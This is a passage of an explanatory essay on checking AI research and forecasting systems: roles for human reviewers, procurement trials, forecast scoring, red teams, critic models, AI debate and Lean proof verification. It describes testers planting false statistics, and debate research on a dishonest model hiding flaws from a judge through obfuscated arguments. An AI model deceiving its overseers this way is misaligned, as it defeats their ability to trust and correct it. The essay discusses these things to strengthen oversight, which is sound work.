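| Corrective | Find and fix errors | Removes a citation that does not support its claim |
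| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Searches by hand during an outage |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the result | Explains why one trial counted for more than another |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the people affected | Meets patients who may lose a treatment |
| Accountability | Accept legal or moral responsibility | Signs the report |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risk | Ticks a box marked "human reviewed" |
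| Friction | Slow the process down | Holds each report for a day |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Keeps a librarian's post in existence |
| Interface | Connect users with the system | Turns a minister's question into a search request |

One person may have several of these roles, but someone who corrects errors needs the authority to change the result, while someone who explains the result only needs to know how the system reached it. A person whose only role is to take the blame needs neither this authority nor this knowledge.

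The roles can also conflict. A reviewer who slows the process may catch more errors but reduces the savings that justified buying the system. Keeping a person involved to protect a job or show respect may make the results less accurate. Crootof and colleagues add that professions often defend their jobs by claiming to correct errors, and that this distracts from improving the algorithm instead.

Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that American bills with human-in-the-loop provisions have continued to appear this year, and that unions and labour advocates value these provisions as protection against job losses. Washington State has passed a law requiring a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. Judging whether such a law works would require knowing whether it was meant mainly to protect patients or physicians' jobs.

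Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether a person should be in the loop, but they advise lawmakers to state the person's role, consider the setting and regulate the whole system. American railway rules, for example, require the designers of automatic train controls to allow for operators' imperfect memory and limited capacity to process information. A similar rule for research assistants might require suppliers to display the exact supporting passage beside each claim, so that checking depends less on the checker's stamina.

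### What a buyer would have to do

Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, that the chosen one is reliable, and that any planned human oversight works. Developers would test the oversight in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system, and the agency would keep monitoring it after adoption. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the published justification. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology. He would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by police.

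A health agency buying an AI research assistant could follow the same approach. Suppose it gives the system 30 questions that its staff have already answered by hand, which makes missing studies easier to spot. Experts then check 300 claims from the system's reports and find that 15 (5%) lack support. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 8%, and the range would be wider if the errors were concentrated in a few reports.

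The agency then tests its checkers by planting 40 errors in the reports and giving the checkers their usual amount of time. If they catch 24, or 60%, and real errors are equally easy to find, checking would reduce the share of unsupported claims from 5% to 2%. A report with 60 claims would still contain about one unsupported claim on average. The agency can compare this with the error rate in reports its staff write without the system.

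The result depends on how much staff time the agency budgets. At six hours per report, checking 200 reports a year takes 1,200 hours, which is most of a full-time job. If the agency will pay for only 300 hours, each report gets 90 minutes, so the trial should also give checkers 90 minutes per report.

After the purchase, the agency would have a second person recheck a random sample of approved reports and would publish the error rate. If someone found a serious error in a published report, the agency would file an incident report recording the system's version, how long the checker had, and whether the supplier knew of the fault. A named manager would have the power to withdraw the system if errors passed a limit set in advance. Setting the limit early matters because an agency that has paid for a system has a reason to keep using it.

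A forecasting system takes longer to test. It may find the answers to past questions online, so the agency would have to test it on open questions and wait for them to resolve before relying on its probabilities.

The contract would require the supplier to disclose its own test results, including the poor ones, and the kinds of question on which the system does badly. The supplier would also have to warn every customer when it learned of a fault, since it may hear of the same problem from many customers who don't know about each other. If it replaced the underlying model, it would have to tell the agency so that the agency could repeat the trial.

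Evidence-synthesis organisations already ask developers for some of this. Under the RAISE recommendations, developers should publish information about the system, clear terms and conditions, evaluations, and details of its strengths, limitations, possible biases and the range of tasks to which the results apply. In mid-2025 Cochrane wrote that many AI tools did not meet the principles of rigour, transparency and replicability on which systematic reviews depend. It was working with some developers, including Covidence, to find out how disclosure could work in practice. Cochrane did not say how many developers comply, and there appears to be no public count. Cochrane also acknowledged that there was no consensus on how accurate an AI tool needs to be, so buyers would have to set their own standard even with full disclosure.

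Trials like these are realistic for a ministry or a large publisher, but not for a doctoral student with a monthly subscription. Universities could share the cost of a trial, although the results would hold only for similar questions and checkers.

### Whether shared responsibility leaves anyone answerable

Supporters of a named checker reply that a duty shared by many people might not bind any of them. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this "the problem of many hands". Lawyers and ethicists also speak of responsibility gaps. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) explains that the concept of *meaningful human control* is meant to close these gaps by specifying how much influence and awareness a person should have.

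Suppose a hospital closes a service because of an AI-written report that cites an invented trial. The supplier points to the warning in its contract, and the purchasing board points to the successful test. The manager blames the checker, who says 90 minutes was not enough. Each has a partial excuse. If whoever signed the report had to answer for it, the patients would at least know whom to question.

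Those who favour institutional responsibility would not excuse the checker altogether. Green would make operators' accountability depend on whether the agency should have been using the algorithm and whether the operators could reasonably do the checking expected of them. Crootof and colleagues think a person may fairly be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A checker who had six hours and a link to the source but never opened the link would be at fault. If the checker had to approve forty reports that day, the fault would lie with the manager who set the quota. The official who signed the justification would answer for the decision to buy the system, and could not later claim they had assumed someone would catch the errors.

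This answer is convincing only if the organisation keeps records of these decisions and someone outside it can act on them. It also lacks a track record. Green found no policy that required agencies to test how people and an algorithm worked together before adopting it. An agency could make a trial easy to pass by planting obvious errors and using well-rested checkers, then cite the result to deflect criticism, as Green says agencies already do with human oversight. Independent testers would make that harder, but they would also make every purchase slower and more expensive.

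## The view that a system should be judged by its record

Some people would measure a system's performance for as long as it is in use, not just in a trial before purchase, and rely on that record instead of having someone approve each output. A forecasting system that had scored well on several hundred questions could then issue its next forecast without review. The idea comes from a long dispute in psychology about whether experts predict people's behaviour better than formulas do.

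### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using information about a person to make a prediction. An expert can weigh the information informally, or a formula based on past cases can produce the answer. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains that Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released.

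*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's account of a typical study. A clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 students at the University of Minnesota by putting their school rank and one test score into an equation. Counsellors, most with doctorates, had those two numbers plus other test results, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The clerk's predictions correlated at 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors. The differences were not statistically significant, so the counsellors' expertise and extra information had no measurable benefit.

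Meehl counted between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. He was cautious about the result because nearly all the studies concerned reoffending, recovery from severe mental illness, or success in training. Some researchers had also tested their formula on the same people they used to build it, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is.

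Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl returned to the question in the journal *Science* in 1989. By then there were nearly 100 comparisons, and the conclusion was the same. One reason they gave was that a formula always produces the same answer from the same data, while an expert's judgement varies with tiredness and recent experience.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. The experts' experience made no difference, and they did relatively worse when they had interview data. Many comparisons were close to ties, but a tie still favours the cheaper method. Meehl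 argued in 1986 that it was unethical to charge a patient or taxpayer ten times as much for a less accurate prediction.

Recht thinks the way researchers score predictions makes this result almost inevitable. Suppose 30 of every 100 prisoners with identical files reoffend. Anyone who has only the file and is scored on the average over all the prisoners can't do better than to give each one a 30% chance of reoffending. A formula that counts past cases will come close to that answer. Recht objects that the people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average.

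These studies do not show that AI forecasting systems are better than people. Meehl's formulas were simple and fixed, while a language model reads open-ended text and may give a different answer on a second run. A language model can also confuse an academic programme with a trucking show, an error that was impossible with the formulas in his book. His standard of proof still applies to AI systems, because it compares methods by their scores over many cases rather than by how convincing their reasoning sounds.

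### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a formula gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. But anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should put the chance near zero, because the injury is almost decisive and the formula did not include it.

Experts may see "broken leg" exceptions too often. Meehl accepted that they could notice real exceptions, but he wanted to score those judgements too. If a clinician says that a case is different, someone should check how often that clinician has been right about such claims before. His book ends with the warning that "always the actuary will have the final word".

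An agency could apply this view to an AI forecasting system by logging every exception. If the system gives a probability of 0.90 and an analyst gives 0.05, the log would contain both numbers, the analyst's reason and the date. After 40 such cases, the agency could compare the system's average score with the analysts' and decide whether to keep allowing exceptions.

A system that searches the news may find out about the broken leg on its own, so there are fewer good reasons to overrule it than a fixed table. But it can also make mistakes that a table can't. An analyst who sees that a takeover forecast relies on a bid that lapsed years earlier has as good a reason to intervene as someone who knows about the professor's leg.

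### How supporters put the case in 2026

Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that the question is now how much human supervision AI forecasting agents still need. A year earlier he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks people often use judgement as a substitute for analysis they have no time to do, whereas a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. He doesn't claim that supervision should end, since the agents still make errors in probability, miss connections and are sometimes overconfident. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the answer.

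In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander argues that it would be foolish to doubt AI forecasting systems on the kinds of question that people have tested heavily, such as who will win an election. He is less sure about their forecasts of long-term, society-wide or very unusual events. When he asked two systems about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, they gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%. His own movement is putting money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside what the systems are good at.

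Alexander admits that it looks bad to reject the first forecast that seriously challenged his worldview. Meehl would have asked how often Alexander's exceptions had been right before. Alexander's partial answer is that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters, who are selected for their unusually accurate past forecasts.

Cost is a large part of the appeal. One of Alexander's test forecasts took five minutes and cost $8. If an analyst had to spend an hour reviewing each one, most of that advantage would disappear.

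### Keeping a record and reading it

A record is useful only if nobody can change it after the outcome. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) describe a public contest, run by their company, in which each system combines its forecasts with a secret string of characters, converts the result into a short code, and publishes the code before the deadline. The system later reveals the forecasts and the string. Anyone can then repeat the conversion to check that no forecast has changed, because a changed forecast would produce a different code.

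An agency could use a simpler method, such as a dated log that the supplier can't edit. The log has to include every question the agency asked, including those the system failed to answer. Otherwise the supplier could improve the record by leaving out hard questions.

Trading profits are a poor record of forecasting accuracy because, unlike the Brier score, they also depend on the timing and size of bets. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a 57-day test in which six models traded with real money. Each lost between 16% and 30.8% on one prediction market, but the average loss on another was only 1.1%.

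The average Brier score does not show what a system is doing wrong. To find out, the agency can put questions with the same stated probability into groups and split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. If a fraction *f* of the events happen, it equals *f*(1 − *f*). Calibration error is the squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each group, averaged over all questions. Resolution measures how well the system separates likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way.

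Suppose a system answers 100 questions using only two probabilities:

| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.80 | 50 | 30 | 60% |

Forty of the 100 events happened, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The calibration gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, whose squares average 0.025. The frequency in each group differs from the overall frequency by 0.2, so resolution is 0.04. The Brier score is 0.24 + 0.025 − 0.04 = 0.225.

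This system is overconfident, but it sorts the questions fairly well. If it had given probabilities of 0.20 and 0.60 instead, its score would have been 0.20. A correction formula might achieve something similar on new questions. Another system could score 0.226, almost the same as this system's actual score, by giving 0.28 for half of the questions and 0.52 for the other half, with both probabilities matching the actual frequencies. Correcting those probabilities would not help, because that system needs better evidence.

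*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a system can score well while being overconfident, but a decision that weighs a probability against costs needs the probability to be right. A council that relied on a flood forecast of 3% when the true risk was 8% could skip a barrier worth building, even if the system ranked every town correctly by flood risk.

A Brier score also has to be compared with a baseline. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the example of rain forecasts. Where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every day gets a score of 0.09 without studying the weather. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day gets 0.25. A score of 0.12 would therefore be poor in the first place and very good in the second.

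Where a prediction market exists, its price is a harder baseline to beat. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract the system's Brier score from the market's on the same questions. If the market price is 0.60, the system's forecast is 0.80 and the event happens, the system scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. A system that copies the market scores zero.

### How many questions a record needs

Suppose two systems answer the same questions, and one has a mean Brier score that is 0.02 better. If the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.15 divided by the square root of the number of questions. The mean difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors to reach the usual 95% threshold, so the square root must be at least 1.96 × 0.15 / 0.02 = 14.7, which requires about 216 resolved questions.

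Even 216 questions may not be enough. If the true difference is 0.02, the observed difference will fall below 0.02, and so miss the threshold, about half the time. Replacing 1.96 with 2.80 in the calculation gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of reaching the threshold.

| True difference in mean Brier score | Questions for a difference of that size to reach the threshold | Questions for an 80% chance of reaching it |
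|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35 | 71 |
| 0.02 | 216 | 441 |
| 0.01 | 864 | 1,764 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate numbers of the same order. They find that detecting an edge of 0.02 over the market with 80% probability takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about four times as many.

Many tests are too small to separate good systems from each other. Murphy used one set of 113 questions and another, ForecastBench, with about 500 per round. With the same standard deviation of 0.15, a difference must be at least about 0.028 to reach the threshold on the first set and 0.013 on the second. In a tournament with 50 questions, it must be at least about 0.042.

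An agency needs even more questions when some of them are related. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026), which examines rankings of models that forecast series of numbers, counts data sources rather than individual tests because tests from the same source are not independent. If an agency's questions came in groups of six about the same event, and the differences within a group had a correlation of 0.3, the agency would need 2.5 times as many questions, or 540 instead of 216.

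### Updates and stopping rules

A good record can go out of date. Recht notes that statistical rules lose accuracy as the population changes, and that medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades after they stop working well. An AI forecasting system's record also goes out of date whenever the supplier replaces the underlying model.

An agency that asks 20 questions a month needs almost 11 months to accumulate 216 resolved questions, even if each resolves immediately. The supplier may update its model several times in that period. The agency could run the old and new versions on the same open questions. If the two versions usually agree, the standard deviation of the difference might be only 0.08, and 62 questions would be enough for a difference of 0.02 to reach the threshold. The supplier would have to keep the old version available until the comparison was finished.

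A forecasting system can be tested faster on past events than on future ones. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* sets each question at an earlier date and allows the system to use only information published before then. The test is fair only if the model has not seen later information, including in its training. AI systems can also supply more questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), they wrote and resolved 1,499 questions, although outside experts reviewed a sample of 149 and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Such questions may differ from the ones the agency needs answered.

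The agency should decide in advance what score would make it stop using the system. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) used a similar rule in a research setting. Before each of four rounds of forecasts about which brands AI systems would mention, it named a main forecasting method. To pass, that method had to beat three simple baselines on two scores, with all 162 answers complete. The named method passed in every round. Because the task was narrow and repetitive, results were much easier to collect than they would be for a ministry forecasting wars.

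Any stopping rule will sometimes be wrong by chance. A system that is really 0.02 better than the baseline, again with a standard deviation of 0.15, will still be behind about 17% of the time after 50 questions and 3% of the time after 200. Deciding after 50 questions would therefore reject more good systems, but waiting for 200 could leave a bad one in use for most of a year. An agency could bring back human review if the system is behind after 50 questions and stop using it if it is still behind after 200. It should set both checkpoints beforehand, because checking after every question makes a false alarm more likely.

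A pass mark can also distort the forecasts. MacKay explains that people have a reason to state their true probabilities only if their reward rises in proportion to their score. A supplier slightly below the mark might make its last forecasts more extreme and hope to get lucky. A supplier above it might play safe, as MacKay did when leading a football prediction tournament at his university with a few games left. He recommends collecting all forecasts in advance. An agency whose questions arrive during the year can't do that, but it could keep the running score secret until the test ends.

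### The same approach for literature screening

A team can judge a screening tool by its recall, the share of all relevant studies that the tool keeps. Unlike with a forecast, a person can score a screening decision immediately by reading the same abstract. The main difficulty is finding the relevant studies that the tool rejected.

Suppose a tool screens 5,000 abstracts, keeps 600 and excludes 4,400. People read all 600 and find 95 relevant studies. They then read a random sample of 400 exclusions and find one more. At that rate, the 4,400 exclusions would contain about 11 relevant studies, so the estimated recall is 95 out of 106, or about 90%.

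That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single study. The true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 99%. To be 95% confident that recall was at least 95%, the team would have to read about 1,700 exclusions and find no relevant studies. That is still less work than reading 4,400 abstracts, and a team that uses the same tool on similar topics could combine the results.

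The people who label the sample also make mistakes. Two people should read each abstract independently and settle their disagreements, or the tool may get credit for wrongly excluding a study that a single labeller also missed. The team also needs to measure how much reading the tool saves, since a tool that keeps everything has perfect recall. Recall counts every study equally, so a tool with 95% recall could still miss the one large trial that would change the conclusion.

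### Rare and distant events

The Brier score barely separates useful forecasts of rare events from useless ones. If an event happens once in 1,000 cases, a system that always forecasts 0% gets an average score of 0.001, close to the perfect score of 0. A system that correctly forecasts 0.1% gets 0.000999, which is hardly different, even though the first system is useless as a warning.

MacKay describes a proper scoring rule that treats the two kinds of error differently. An earthquake forecaster who gives a probability *q* scores 1 − *q* if there is no earthquake and 1 − *q* + ln *q* if there is one. Raising a forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the score by about a tenth in a quiet period. If an earthquake happens, it reduces the penalty from the logarithm from 13.8 to 2.3.

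A better scoring rule still needs events to score. Suppose a system puts the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant at 1% a year when the true risk is 5%. Ten years without an explosion would be 90% likely if the system were right and 60% likely at the true risk, so a quiet decade would be weak evidence about which figure is right. Records from other plants would help. If 50 similar plants each had a true risk of 5%, and explosions at them were independent, the chance of a year without any would be only 8%.

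A distant event may have no comparable cases to pool into a record. Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. One gave a probability of 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is weak evidence, because they may all have relied on the same studies and assumptions. In 2040 there will be a single result to check the forecasts against, and both systems will probably be long obsolete.

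An agency could instead ask the system about earlier steps, such as whether a nasal spray against colds will enter a large trial by 2029. The answers would show whether the system understands the near-term research, but it could forecast every trial correctly and still be wrong about how many people would use the spray.

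## The view that checkers need organised opposition and machine help

A track record takes months to build, and even a good one doesn't show which claim in today's report is wrong. Supporters of structured challenge would assign a person or a machine to look for faults in every important conclusion before anyone relies on it, so that the checker doesn't have to notice them unprompted.

### Why a careful reader may not be enough

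Someone reading a fluent report alone sees only the evidence it includes. If the report recommends home visits by nurses based on one small trial and omits two larger trials that found no effect, nothing in the text prompts the reader to ask about them. Someone told to argue that home visits don't work would start by looking for such trials.

AI systems may also become too capable for people to check reliably. Better systems make fewer errors, but the remaining errors tend to be harder to spot, and the systems can produce far more text than anyone can read. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a 1,147-page proof in mathematical physics by an OpenAI model, which the company gave to a committee of five physicists. Reviewers who tire partway through a proof that long are a weak safeguard against errors.

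A critic can be useful without being cleverer than the author, because finding one mistake in an argument can be much easier than building the argument. Confirming the mistake can be easier still, so a checker who could never have written the report may be able to judge a specific objection to it.

The main drawback of organised opposition is the time it takes to answer objections, many of which will be mistaken. A persuasive critic can also talk a checker out of a correct conclusion.

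### Procedures for people

In devil's advocacy, a group writes down its provisional conclusion and its reasons. One member then lists the assumptions behind the conclusion, picks those that would most weaken it if they were false, and presents the best available case against it. The group must answer each point in writing or change the conclusion. Members can easily ignore the objections because they know the advocate is playing a part, but having to write answers makes this harder.

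The premortem, a method from the psychologist Gary Klein, begins by assuming that the conclusion was wrong. If a forecasting system gives a merger a 90% chance of closing by March, the leader tells the team to imagine that it is April and the merger has collapsed. Each member writes down possible reasons, such as a lender withdrawing or a rival making a higher bid. They do this alone so that the most senior person's theory doesn't shape the others. The leader then goes around the table collecting one reason at a time, and the team investigates any that the system's reasoning left out. The exercise also makes failure vivid, so the team shouldn't lower the probability merely because it has thought of ten ways the merger could fail.

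People tend to look for evidence that fits the explanation they already favour. Richards Heuer of the CIA developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to counter this. The analyst puts several explanations in the columns of a table and the evidence in the rows, then works across one row at a time, marking whether that evidence fits each explanation. For example, an AI-written report might credit a lower speed limit for a fall in a town's road deaths:

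| Evidence | Lower speed limit | Less traffic in the region | New national counting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths fell by 30% | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Average speeds did not change | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Deaths fell as much in nearby towns with the old limit | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Hospitals treated 30% fewer crash injuries | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |

The fall in recorded deaths fits all three explanations, so it can't help the analyst choose between them, even if the report presents it as the main evidence. The analyst looks for the explanation that conflicts with the least evidence, which here is less traffic, and then checks which rows that result depends on. If the speed readings and the figures from nearby towns were both unreliable, the speed limit would be a plausible explanation again. Traffic counts would be the obvious thing to look up next. The method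 can't find a true explanation that nobody put in the table, although a language model can easily suggest more explanations to add.

A red team is a separate group that acts as an opponent, usually against a whole system rather than a single report. The team and the system's owner agree on what it may attack and what counts as success. Testers might ask leading questions, plant a web page with an invented statistic, or put a retracted paper among the sources to see whether the error reaches the final report. They record each attempt so that the owner can reproduce any fault, fix it and repeat the attack. These attacks can expose weaknesses that rarely appear in ordinary use, so a red team's success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary reports are wrong.

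In independent double assessment, which is common in systematic reviews, two people judge the same material without seeing each other's answers. They discuss their disagreements, and a third person decides any they can't resolve. Flemyng and colleagues cite a 13% risk that a single screener will wrongly exclude a relevant study. If two screeners each had that risk and their mistakes were independent, both would exclude the same relevant study 1.7% of the time. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.3, because some abstracts mislead everyone, the figure would be about 5%.

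The overlap between two checkers' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose one finds 12 faults in a report and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. The second checker found two-thirds of the faults that the first found, so the second checker's 10 faults are probably about two-thirds of the total. That implies about 15 faults, of which the two checkers have found 14 and missed one. The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to see.

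### Splitting a report into claims and giving it a critic

Software can do the most tedious part of a provenance check. It splits the report into separate claims, rewrites each one to make sense by itself, searches the cited source for the relevant passage, and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not found. A person can then start with the claims that failed. Splitting can change a claim's meaning, for example by dropping the words that limited it to heart-failure patients. The procedure also misses whatever the report leaves out, as a manual provenance check does.

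A critic model reads the whole text and lists its faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues had a model write criticisms of answers that people were reviewing. The reviewers could adopt a criticism, edit it or write their own, and found more flaws with this help than without it. The critic had learned from data supplied by the same pool of reviewers, so it mainly helped them apply their own standards more carefully, which is easier than finding faults that no reviewer would recognise.

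A critic can save a lot of reading even if many of its objections are wrong. If a report has 60 claims, 3 of them unsupported, and a critic flags 90% of the unsupported claims and 10% of the supported ones, it will flag an average of 2.7 unsupported claims and 5.7 supported ones. A checker who read only those eight or so claims would see almost all the unsupported ones, whereas ten claims picked at random would include an average of only 0.5. There would still be a 27% chance that the critic had missed at least one unsupported claim, and a checker who read only the flagged claims would miss it too.

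The critic also needs to run its own searches, or it will probably miss the same studies as the writer.

### Debate between two models

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose a contest between two models. Both answer the same question, then take turns making statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One model's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

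If one model's answer included the claim that home visits halve hospital admissions among older people, the opposing model could quote the line in the trial report that limits the finding to patients with heart failure, and the judge would only have to read that line.

Debate is mainly a way to train models. Once a model has learned to give answers that hold up against an opponent's objections, a user can accept its answer without running a debate. An organisation could also stage a debate about a finished report and read the arguments, which is closer to devil's advocacy.

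The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false argument, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If a conclusion depends on five claims, each of which depends on five more, and so on for ten levels, the bottom level contains almost 10 million claims, far too many for a judge to read. In a debate, the honest model disputes one claim at each level, so the judge follows ten steps to reach a claim simple enough to check.

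Irving, Christiano and Amodei make a similar argument using complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to solve. A judge with limited time and no debaters can verify only answers that come with a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle questions from what most experts believe is a much larger class.

A simplified version of the game shows when a model does better by being honest. Let *r* be the chance that an honest model beats a lying one, and assume that two honest models, or two liars, each win half the time. Against an honest opponent, a model wins with probability 1 − *r* if it lies and ½ if it is honest. Against a liar, it wins with probability ½ if it lies and *r* if it is honest. In both cases, honesty is the better strategy only if *r* is greater than ½. When it is, two honest models are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain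 by changing its strategy alone.

An *r* of 0.6 would be enough for training to favour honesty, but in debates between an honest model and a liar, the judge would still choose the liar four times in ten.

### What debate depends on

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on making AI systems act as people intend, calls the advantage of truth over falsehood a critical assumption of debate. This assumption can fail even when the honest model knows its opponent's conclusion is false. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest model hides a flaw so well that the honest model can only guess where it is.

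For example, an argument might have 1,000 steps, each looking 99.9% certain. If the doubts are independent, the chance that every step is right is only 37%. The honest model has good reason to reject the conclusion, but any single step it disputes is almost certainly sound. The original design allowed a judge to treat a failure to refute an argument as reliable proof of it, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), but obfuscated arguments make that unsafe.

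Debate also needs a competent judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* credits Irving and Askell (2019) with the idea that debate helps only judges above a minimum level of ability. The original rules told judges to vote against any debater they caught lying. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* dropped this rule, partly because a judge can't always tell whether a debater has lied. It also let judges interact with the debaters between turns and let debaters quote evidence.

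People don't have time to judge every debate. *AI Alignment* suggests training models to predict the judges' decisions, but then someone has to check the predictions too.

Forecasts are especially hard to debate. One model can point out a factual error, such as another model's reliance on a takeover bid that lapsed years ago. But if they agree on the facts and argue for probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, the judge can't look up which is right, and the more persuasive model may win.

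### Formal proof as the limiting case

In mathematics, an argument can be split until no step requires judgement. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof consists of steps so basic that a computer can check each one, which takes persuasion out of the process. Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow, however fluent the accompanying explanation.

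On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an unreleased model, with Lean proofs for many of them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts covered 372 families of results and came from a test of roughly 4,000 problems. Quanta Magazine reports that about a third of the results have formal proofs, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites OpenAI's own figure of about 42% of the main results. OpenAI promised to keep adding formal proofs, which may explain the difference.

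A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that all depended on an argument with a sign error, and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error. Proof checkers are very good at catching sign errors. In the Infobae article, the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend argues that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and said that only seven seemed relevant and only one had a formal proof.

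A proof that Lean accepts shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in the code. The checking program could contain a bug, but running several independently written checkers greatly reduces that risk. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the author claims in words.

Software can make checking easier. According to ASCII's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, with four pages of explanation and about 17 million lines of Lean code. Members of the Lean community used two independent tools to confirm that the statement the code proved matched the standard definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. People then had to understand that definition, rather than 17 million lines, to know what the code proved.

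A correctly translated theorem may still not be the one people wanted. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of a prize problem about the mathematics of particle physics. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, objects that the official description of the problem doesn't accept this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. Lean can't settle that dispute, because the disagreement is about what the prize problem requires.

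Lean's acceptance of a formal proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct either. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, but the written proof was still wrong. This can happen because the usual test of success is whether Lean accepts the code, not whether the code makes the same argument as the written proof.

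Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One bound in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean bound needs five, so Lean verified a weaker claim. Bastounis and colleagues do not allege that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

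A valid proof may also have been published already. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that in 2025 an OpenAI manager announced solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, but GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. The owner of the website that listed the problems as open meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

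Formal checking is quickly becoming more practical. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. These tools can also help human authors. The startup Axiom Math says it found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers while formalising another large result.

Most research reports can't be checked this way, because no set of axioms determines whether home visits keep people out of hospital. Software can check whether a quotation appears in its source or a calculation gives the stated result. People still have to judge whether the trial was sound and whether its participants resemble the patients they want to help.

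### Where the four views part

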